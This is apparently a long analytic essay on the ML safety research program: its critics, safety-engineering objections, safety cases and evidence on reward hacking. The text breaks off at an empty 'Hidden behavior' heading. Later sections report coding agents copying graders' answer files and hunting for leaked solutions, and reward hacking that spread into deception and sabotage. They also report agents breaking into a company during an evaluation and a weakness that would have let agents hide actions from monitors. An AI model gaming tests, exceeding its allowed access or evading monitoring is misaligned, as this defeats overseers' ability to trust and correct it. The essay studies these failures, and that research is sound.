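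The founders would agree with much of this. They made systemic safety one of their research areas, and Woodside and Hendrycks wrote at length about organizations and incentives. But the systemic-safety proposals of 2021 were mainly ML tools for cyberdefense and for advising leaders, and none gave patients or workers a say in how institutions use AI. A report from the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society on a workshop that Lazar helped organize calls community advocacy groups a notable omission from much work on AI safety, but it doesn't specify exactly what these groups should do.

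Nelson had also led the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) says the Blueprint drew on conventional safety science and treated safety as preventing unintended harm through limits on data use, independent audits and attention to discrimination. Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objected to so broad a meaning, telling Semafor that it confuses the survival of civilization with the question of who appears in generated pictures. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, argue that people should judge all efforts to reduce harm from AI on their merits. By that standard, neither the 2021 agenda nor a fairness audit gets priority merely because of the field it came from.

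### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made the most systematic study of how the AI safety community sustains itself. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, describes the people drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk as an "epistemic community". By this Ahmed and colleagues mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where the community develops and passes on its ideas:

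- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

The Princeton CITP notice for a talk by Ahmed lists her coauthors as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, and mentions a second project on how alignment researchers work.

Ahmed and colleagues find that community-building and research reinforce each other. Their example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Bostrom's 2014 book), follows the forums and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers posted on the same forums in her spare time. In their account, prizes matter because they spread the community's ideas as well as rewarding answers. Members then carry those ideas into companies, universities and government. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture before they can judge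 the claims that come out of it.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is about AI safety as a whole. Its abstract and introduction don't mention ML safety or CAIS, but they do mention the FTX Future Fund, which sponsored the NeurIPS workshop. CAIS's courses and contests fit the pattern well. The student in the example does not, because she begins with ideas about humanity's future, while Hendrycks wanted to reach people who would begin with an interesting technical problem and might never visit a forum.

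A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), calls the study an ethnography and uses it to warn about monoculture, in which a close network relies on trust and reputation and may not notice its shared mistakes. It proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to publish their evidence so that outsiders can challenge it. ML safety was partly an attempt to escape such a network, but its founders wanted people who cared about existential risk to keep steering the field. Newcomers might therefore diversify its methods without having much influence over its aims.

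Ahmed has since put her criticism more sharply. Computer Says Maybe's podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarizes her view that the community depends on a sense of urgency it keeps reproducing, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. That description fits the 2021 agenda poorly, because Hendrycks and colleagues treated fear of foreign rivals as something that stops governments from writing strong safety rules.

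A study of this kind can show how people come to share a belief, but not whether it is true. Climate scientists also have conferences, prizes and career advice. To count against AI safety, a study would have to show that members ignore results they dislike, or that prize judges favor entries that agree with the sponsor.

### The skeptics in machine learning

The best-known essay by skeptical ML researchers, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, came out in 2023, not long after CAIS's Statement on AI Risk. In it, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar warned that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep society from dealing with the disruption AI causes now. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Richards works at Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Statement. Researchers at the same institution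 therefore disagreed about the risk, and "mainstream machine learning" had no common position for the founders to pretend to share.

*A Response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's*, by an undergraduate who disclaims expertise, complains that the essay opens with the usual tactic of calling long-term risk a distraction. The complaint has some force because the essay claims both that the danger of extinction is an illusion and that it is a distraction. These claims need separate support, since either could be true without the other.

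*Existential Risk?*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, replied to the Statement within a week. Its writer respected several of the signers but couldn't see how AI would cause extinction, and asked for a discussion of realistic risks.

LeCun has been much harsher, telling the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous" and calling the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S." in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024. He argues that language models don't understand the physical world and cannot plan well, and that an intelligent system would not necessarily want to dominate people. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that works on other designs, and in September 2026 he still held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

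LeCun has also compared making human-level AI safe today to making jet engines safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made them very safe by working on real engines. The founders drew the opposite lesson from aircraft, that the most critical safety decisions come early in development. These lessons conflict less than they seem to, since even early in development there is already something to work on. Woodside and Hendrycks shared LeCun's impatience with theories of hypothetical machines and wanted researchers to experiment on the systems they had. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against the older theoretical tradition than against ML safety.

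### Which criticisms apply to this program

| Criticism | Main target | Connection to ML safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru's essay | Effective altruism's donors and the companies they funded | Mentions a workshop that matches the program's own |
| Gebru and Torres | The attempt to build AGI | Concerns some of the movements that supplied funders and ideas |
| *AI safety on whose terms?* | Technical AI safety | Applies to most of the 2021 agenda |
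| *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* | The AI safety community | Describes methods that CAIS also used |
| Richards and colleagues | Warnings of extinction | Applies to CAIS's public warning more than to its research |
| *Existential Risk?* | The Statement on AI Risk | Answers CAIS directly, on the same issue |
| LeCun | Belief in an AI takeover | Undermines one motive for the research |

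Most of these critics were addressing something broader than ML safety. Their objections may still apply to the program, but a criticism of OpenAI or longtermism needs further argument before it counts against a paper on anomaly detection.

### Did the money change the research?

Critics are right that donors worried about existential risk paid for much of the program. It is harder to show that their money changed what researchers worked on. Judging by the poster titles, the NeurIPS prizes did little that year to draw researchers to new topics, if that was their purpose.

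Fellowships and student groups may have had more effect, because they reach people who have not yet chosen a subject. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses within a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's university fellowship paid many of the student leaders. The groups taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits. This supports Gebru's claim that recruitment begins early, although the article is about AI safety groups in general, and the students who joined may already have shared the worry.

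Safety grants take money from AI ethics only if they would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. A donor motivated by fear of extinction would more likely have spent the money on preventing another remote catastrophe, or on fighting malaria, than on audits of hiring software. The National Science Foundation's program is a better example for the critics, because the public part of its budget could have paid for other AI research.

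ML safety can also divert people from work on present harms. If it attracts 100 doctoral students and 95 of them would otherwise have worked on raising image benchmark scores, that work loses at most 5 students. If 40 would have studied fairness, the loss is serious. Hendrycks recruited mainly among ordinary ML researchers, which makes the first case more likely, but nobody has surveyed the students.

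### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

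The headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which was much greater to begin with. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about bias.

This is weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. A person can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee that has time for ten hearings and spends six on extinction has at most four left for discrimination. Reading a few headlines is also different from being exposed to years of news coverage. To test the claim for governments, a researcher would have to compare hearings, budgets and enforcement before and after the warnings of 2023. The comparison would also have to account for the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier,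 which drew politicians' attention to every kind of AI risk.

One version of the distraction claim fits the 2021 paper better. The paper left research on fairness, privacy and ethics out of its scope, so a student who learned about AI's harms only from the agenda would have encountered very little of that literature. The student would have lacked knowledge more than concern, and a few weeks of reading in the course could have supplied it.

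### How much depends on the speculative premises

Skeptics have continued to attack the case for existential risk since 2023. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a reply to the scenario *AI 2027* and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes that AI systems will redesign themselves into something far beyond human control. It argues that people still choose the objectives, the data and the space of designs that any automated search explores, and that no leading model had invented an architecture that its creators did not supply. Claims about what no model has done go out of date quickly, and AI companies have since handed more of their research to their own models.

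Little in ML safety depends on this dispute, because a model could deceive its operators, or help an attacker shut down a power grid, without redesigning itself. The founders' eight hazards also include people handing their skills over to machines and persuasive AI that damages public judgment, both close to topics that AI ethics researchers study.

The program's parts depend to very different degrees on the premise that AI poses an existential risk. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a founder of the program puts it at 5%. The skeptic has one-fiftieth as much reason to fund work on power aversion *as a defense against extinction*, but almost as much reason to fund malware detection, because malware does damage every day. Near-term uses are enough to justify research on the reliability topics, but they are a much weaker justification for work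 on a machine that does moral philosophy.

By 2026 researchers could also test part of the premise by checking whether real systems hide what they are doing from their overseers. This was mostly a thought experiment for the theorists of the 2000s. LeCun may be right about the long-term limits of language models and still be wrong about what current ones can do.

### Motive and safety culture

The charge of concealed motive is true of the 2021 paper's wording, as Hendrycks himself said, but it is much weaker for what followed. The forum announcement of the NeurIPS workshop opened with existential risk. The ML Safety Newsletter introduced the same workshop through the four areas of the 2021 agenda, but advertised awards for "AI Risk Analyses" alongside the best-paper awards. The emphasis changed with the audience, but each notice also included what the other emphasized. The Center for AI Safety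 now lists improving the reliability of AIs among its research activities and, on the same page, advocacy among its other work.

A researcher's motive is also weak evidence about the quality of the work. If an adversarial training method makes a classifier harder to fool, it does so regardless of what its inventor believes about the long-term future. Motives matter more when people choose which problems to fund or judge prizes, because readers can't check those decisions by running the code. The critics would have a stronger case if they questioned how CAIS chose its prize winners rather than why its founders entered the field.

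Woodside and Hendrycks saw such attacks as a threat to safety culture. If respected scientists mock the idea of catastrophic failure, a junior engineer who notices something alarming may keep quiet. LeCun's remarks could have this effect.

The argument does not work against Gebru, Lazar and Nelson, or Ahmed and colleagues. These critics want companies to take more responsibility for harm, and several of them ask for audits and public evidence, which safety engineers would recognize as part of a good safety culture. Gebru's account of losing her job after warning about large language models describes the kind of failure Woodside and Hendrycks wanted organizations to prevent.

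## The objection from safety engineers

Woodside and Hendrycks took many of their ideas about accidents from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems. Others who draw on her work object that AI researchers borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its practice. In their view, a researcher could raise robustness scores for years without learning whether any particular system is safe to use.

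The objection is older than the 2021 agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), first presented at a workshop in 2020, compared three problems from the 2016 list with failures of real systems.

### What the crash investigators found

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. Although this sounds like a problem for reliability researchers, Uber was testing the car because it expected such failures, and it had put a driver inside to deal with them. The driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterward how drivers had behaved but rarely did.

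Raji and Dobbe write that US investigators gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports more exactly that the investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. They blamed those factors on Uber's safety culture.

Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had failed to recognize a truck in Florida and hit it, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver could have braked at any time, so the car was "safely interruptible" in the language of AI safety research, but its design had let him stop paying attention for long periods.

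In a third case, a cancer center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on medical guidelines and journals. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the project ended.

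Better perception would have prevented both crashes, so these cases don't show that robustness research is useless. But Uber did not yet have a car with good enough perception, whereas it could have started checking on its drivers right away.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Dobbe quotes Leveson's best-known lesson, that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification, because the parts may interact in a way nobody planned for or the specification may have left something out. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous two decades to flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

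She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst outside conditions. A railway crossing with its gates up as a train approaches is in a hazardous state even if no car comes. The definition is practical because engineers can control the gates but not the traffic.

### A hazard analysis beside a robustness score

A benchmark gives researchers a fixed set of inputs and a way to score models on them. A safety engineer starts by defining a system and its use, then lists the hazards, derives requirements that would prevent them, and argues from evidence that the system meets those requirements.

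In a hypothetical emergency department, a nurse enters each new patient's symptoms, pulse, temperature and blood pressure. A model predicts how likely the patient is to need intensive care within a day, and the hospital's software orders the waiting list by that prediction.

Researchers test the model's robustness on 10,000 old records, adding small measurement errors and rewording the notes. It still sorts 96% of patients correctly into urgent and not urgent. A rival model sorts 93% correctly, so the hospital buys the first one. But the score counts rushing a patient with a sprained ankle to a doctor and leaving a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room as equal errors. It also doesn't measure anything that happens after the prediction.

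For the same department, an engineer could use Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes its steps. The analysts identify the losses that the people involved want to avoid. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Then they look for unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen.

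The loss here is that a patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment came too late. The hazard is that a patient needs urgent care while nobody is due to check on him. The model ranks patients, a nurse watches the room and can change the order, and a doctor sees whoever is at the top of the list. Dobbe lists four ways control can fail, and each has a counterpart in the waiting room.

| Control error | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
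|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The model ranks a patient with blood poisoning low | The training data include few patients of his age | A nurse can move anyone up the list without permission |
| Missing action | A patient has no rank | Nobody entered his temperature, and the software puts blanks last | The software alerts a nurse to every unranked patient |
| Wrong timing | A patient gets the right rank on arrival but worsens two hours later | The model runs only once | A nurse checks everyone again every 30 minutes |
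| Action that stops too soon | An urgent patient goes for an X-ray and loses his place | The software closes his entry when he leaves the room | Only a doctor or nurse can cancel an urgent rank |

The model makes a mistake only about the patient with blood poisoning. A perfect model would not fix the problems of the missing temperature, the single prediction and the closed entry. In those cases, every part may follow its specification, yet the waiting room is still dangerous.

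Suppose that each month the model ranks 8 urgent patients too low, and 12 others get the right rank but worsen while they wait. Halving the model's errors would help 4 of these 20 people. If the half-hourly check catches three-quarters of them, it helps 15. If the hospital had bought the rival model, which ranks 14 urgent patients too low, and used the check, six or seven of the 26 endangered patients would still go unnoticed, compared with 20 for the better model without the check. This is why Leveson says that high reliability isn't necessary.

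Engineers also rate the hazards to decide which to deal with first. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses a scheme from a US military standard that rates severity from 1 to 4 and frequency from A to E. One of her sample entries is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data represented some groups poorly. She rates it 2B, meaning critical and probable. A missed cancer can kill, and death belongs in category 1, so these ratings depend on judgment too. Engineers then add safeguards and rate the hazard again, until no unacceptable risk remains.

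One advantage of the robustness score is that any laboratory can reproduce it and any hospital can use it to compare models. The hazard analysis applies to one department, and somebody would have to revise it if the hospital moved the X-ray room.

### How well the methods carry over

Khlaaf, who wrote her paper for the security company Trail of Bits, gives examples of borrowed terms that lost their original meaning. In computer security, for example, "red teaming" tests whether an organization can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful outputs, which she considers closer to stress testing. She worries that such terms make the work sound more rigorous than it is.

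Her larger complaint is that alignment is a system requirement. An aligned system does what people intend, and Khlaaf treats that like any other statement of what a product is for. Safety engineers study the harm a system may do even when it meets its requirements. The triage software that closes a patient's entry, for example, may be doing exactly what the hospital asked for. This criticism applies to anyone who equates alignment with safety, but the 2021 agenda did not, since alignment was only one of its four areas.

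Khlaaf also objects to some of the methods that AI researchers did borrow. Several had proposed Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to set priorities. Khlaaf points out that the method suits hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at measured rates. Software fails systematically, so if the triage model is wrong about a certain kind of patient, it may be wrong about nearly every such patient until somebody changes it.

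Khlaaf recommends defining an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a snowy city. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. For a general-purpose model, she wants a separate assessment for each intended use, because nobody could evaluate the model for every conceivable task.

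This is sensible for a hospital, but it is harder to apply to a model that millions of people use for purposes its developers never listed. Khlaaf also admits that nobody can yet quantify the failures of ML models as engineers do with simpler control systems, and that many methods for checking ordinary software don't work on them. The 2021 paper made much the same point about earlier software methods. A model's designer decides how it learns but not what it learns. Safety engineers therefore had no finished practice for the founders to adopt. Better tests of robustness and hidden functions would supply some of the evidence needed for a hazard analysis.

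Rismani and colleagues asked whether people in industry would use FMEA and STPA. Between June and August 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of ML. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tire as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten.

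The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would give useful structure to their work. They had no shared definition of social or ethical risk, and some worked at companies where reviews were optional for product teams. Many liked that STPA begins with the people who might be harmed. But they doubted that their employers would adopt such methods, because companies reward teams for launching products. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Others could not see how to apply them to a language model with no defined use.

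These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, most of them at large companies. Nobody used either method on a product for the study, so it can't show that the methods prevent harm. It does suggest that incentives are as big an obstacle as ignorance, as the founders of ML safety had also argued.

### The founders' reply

The founders could answer that they were among the few ML researchers who took safety engineering seriously. They cite Leveson and stress social factors, and their course opens with hazard analysis. A poster at their 2022 workshop was apparently an early version of the study by Rismani and colleagues.

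The founders and Dobbe agree closely on how accidents happen but differ over reliability. Hendrycks wrote that it is hard to be safe without high reliability, and he and Mazeika measured safety by the number of nines in a probability such as 99.9%. Leveson denies that high reliability is necessary for safety and thinks people may understand risk better without such probabilities.

Specifying which component has to be reliable resolves part of this disagreement. The triage model can make mistakes if the nurse's check catches them, but then the check has to work. Engineers in other industries accept this, and according to Khlaaf they set targets for how rarely a safety function may fail when needed. Hendrycks is right about those functions, but his claim is weaker for the rest of the system.

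The founders' reply is less convincing when compared with what the 2021 agenda asked researchers to do. Most of the projects it proposed, from harsher benchmarks to forecasting systems, would produce a score or a tool. None of its twelve problems is to examine a system already in use, find out whom it could harm and derive requirements for its operators.

The X-Risk Sheets come closer, but they start from a finished piece of research, and its author explains which catastrophe it might help prevent. A safety engineer starts with the harm and looks for what would prevent it, which may be another nurse on the night shift or a decision not to use the model at all.

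It would be unfair to expect every ML researcher to do the engineer's job. A metallurgist can test steel without analyzing the hazards of a bridge. But someone has to connect research on ML components to the safety of whole systems. The National Science Foundation's program did ask applicants about whole systems, but the agenda offered little help with making that connection. Dobbe (2025) was still making this complaint four years after the agenda appeared, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

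### Safety cases for advanced models

AI developers have since begun to borrow safety cases, as well as vocabulary, from safety engineering. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Such reports are common in aviation and nuclear power.

A safety case for the triage system might claim that the hospital can safely use it whenever at least two nurses are on duty. Records of the half-hourly checks would support part of the argument, and drills with missing temperatures would support another. The robustness score would support only the claim that small measurement errors seldom change a patient's rank.

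In August 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any yet built. The easiest case to make is that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, and in November AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. It expected such arguments to stop working as models improved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's critical level of cyber capability.

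A developer then has to argue that a capable model won't do harm, or that other safeguards will stop it. *Toward Safety Cases for AI Scheming* outlines a case that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly pursuing its own goals, but acknowledges that the outline lacks details crucial to a strong argument. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says making such a case is difficult partly because a failure can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If a model turns hostile once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but 10 million uses will produce about ten cases.

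The same discussion includes the objection that people tasked with arguing for safety may reason toward the answer they want. Other industries have this problem too, and they usually address it with an independent reviewer. Safety researchers were also still debating the basic form of safety arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) aims to rethink the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI.

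OpenAI moved toward safety cases after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. This happened before any release, so a safety case that covered only public use would have missed it. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, wanted stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

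Some of OpenAI's new rules resemble the requirements a hazard analysis produces. According to Help Net Security, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about an agent's actions. If staff then cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Like the nurse's half-hourly check, these rules concern people and timing, and an engineer could not learn from a model's benchmark score whether anyone follows them.

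OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Khlaaf had earlier given a draft of that standard as an example of what people mistake for risk assessment. The standard helps an organization handle risks in general, but it does not identify the hazards of a particular system.

OpenAI's own committees review many of its decisions, but outsiders have found faults that matter to any safety case based on monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Even a monitor that correctly judged every action it saw would have missed these. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses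 affecting its production safeguards, but as of late October they had not verified the fixes.

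## Whether reliability research helped with dangerous AI behavior

A developer who wants to argue that a capable model is safe needs methods that work on models that cheat or hide things. The founders of ML safety expected reliability research to produce many of these methods, and in 2022 they argued for this mostly by analogy. By late 2026, researchers had caught many models cheating at their tasks, so they could compare what had happened with the predictions made in 2021.

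The founders could be right about a problem but wrong about how to solve it. For instance, they predicted that agents would exploit errors in a learned reward, and that research on adversarial examples would help prevent this.

### Optimizing a learned reward

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that advances in robustness and monitoring were "key to mitigating proxy gaming". A year later one of them, John Schulman, helped measure proxy gaming in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper is about reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train language models on tasks that are hard to score automatically.

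Checking whether a higher predicted score still means a better answer takes a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

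They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Number of answers to choose from | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
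| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 answers to choose from, the proxy already scored a tornado answer above the right one. The gold score recovers in the last two rows because results for a single question are noisy, but the average over many questions rises and then falls.

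The last row also shows a weakness in the experiment. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so it too was an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture any gap between the labels and what people want.

They measured the amount of optimization with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the optimized model gives every answer with the same probability as the original model, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The results fit simple curves when *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

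Best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. A larger α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner.

The best-of-*n* curve has slope α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak is then at *d* = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers, and the gain there is 1 standard deviation of the gold score. Choosing from 22,000 answers brings *d* to 3 and the gain down to 0.75. With 24 million answers, *d* is 4 and the gain is zero, so all that searching achieves no more than taking the first answer. (The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).)

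Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues' explanation for the fall supports the founders. They think it comes mainly from distribution shift, one of the oldest subjects in reliability research, because the proxy is scoring answers unlike anything in its training data. If the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, just more slowly. But a reward model trained on answers where longer was better, for example, may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

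The value of β also fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as an improvement in robustness. Earlier that year, Hendrycks and Woodside had written that adversarial robustness had no economically feasible scaling laws, even against very simple adversaries. Reward models seem to have been an easier case, at least against the optimizers of 2022. Writers on existential risk worry most about models that could actively manipulate a proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to do this, and that the curves might break down for models that could.

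### What made learned rewards more robust

If the problem came only from the reward model, removing that model might solve it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested training methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. (The Center for AI Safety helped fund a lab involved in the work.) They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

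Quality still rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the methods allowed a lot of movement, the models performed best after a quarter of the training data. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fit these results well, but a quadratic in *d* fit about equally well. Making a reward network harder to exploit can't be a complete remedy, because the same failure appears without one.

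More human feedback helps, but the gains grow slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest attainable true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain followed that formula exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴ comparisons, or a trillion.

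The exact formula for the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit far worse in every setting. Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit of this form in a simplified model where the quality of each answer is independent of every other answer's, so a reward model could learn nothing about an answer that nobody had compared. Real reward models can generalize, so the proof alone does not establish the limit for them, but the experiments showed the same slow growth.

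The practical lesson for developers is to limit optimization to what the data can support. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had calculated that training a new reward model on fresh feedback at *k* points during optimization would add β*d* log *k* to the gain, if α and β stayed constant.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles reduced the damage from overoptimization, including one with the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title. Of these remedies, ensembles come closest to a method carried over from reliability research, which commonly treats disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty. They fail when every model makes the same mistake, which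 is also a familiar weakness.

The founders described the problem with learned rewards well, and one family of reliability methods helped modestly. Larger reward models, more feedback and earlier stopping account for most of the other improvements, and none of these came out of research on altered images.

### Agents that look for the answer

By 2026 many developers were training coding agents with tests instead of learned rewards. The agent received a software problem and earned its reward if its solution passed the tests. This left no neural network in the scoring for the agent to attack. The agents still cheated by exploiting loopholes in the environment, as the boat-racing agent had done years earlier.

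*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. The models took shortcuts in between 0% of cases (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and early training as R1-Zero but learned much less from reinforcement learning, took them in 0.6% of cases. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused the difference but doesn't prove it, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

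A zero also doesn't show that a model never cheats. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks, and a model that cheats once in 100 tasks could easily finish them all without being caught.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file of the grader's answers and copied them. Once Thaman removed access to the file, the same model did the work honestly. Across the benchmark, simple changes of this kind cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

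Developers have encountered the same problem in their own training runs. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training copied solutions from a project's stored history or from spare copies of its code. The developers deleted this material and protected the test files from changes.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine coding models on 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects, running each model three times per problem. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed every trace of the real solutions, but nearly every model still searched for them. The searches were rare on the easier problems and concentrated on the hardest ones, usually starting after an honest attempt had stalled.

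Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak the answer. That would explain why they kept searching where there was nothing to find, although the experiment did not compare models trained with and without leaks. Gui also chose problems likely to provoke cheating, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. Gui's most serious category of search includes things an honest engineer might do for other reasons, such as looking through the software installed on the machine.

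In the founders' risk equation, closing loopholes reduces exposure but leaves the hazard in place. An attempt to reduce the hazard itself was less successful. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested character training, which is supposed to give a model stable values, on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The model was then trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating and given new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution would fail. Character training did not prevent the cheating.

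The most worrying evidence comes from an Anthropic study that Thaman describes. Models that had learned to exploit their coding environments also misbehaved more broadly in some tests, including through deception and acts resembling sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. Hendrycks had argued that a reliability failure could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal, and the study supports this fairly directly, since a badly built test is an ordinary reliability problem.

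The problem statement from reliability research applied almost completely to coding, but the methods that reduced cheating came from ordinary software engineering, where keeping the answer key from the test-taker is an old idea. Robustness research has not solved its original problem either, since language models remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

### Hidden behavior

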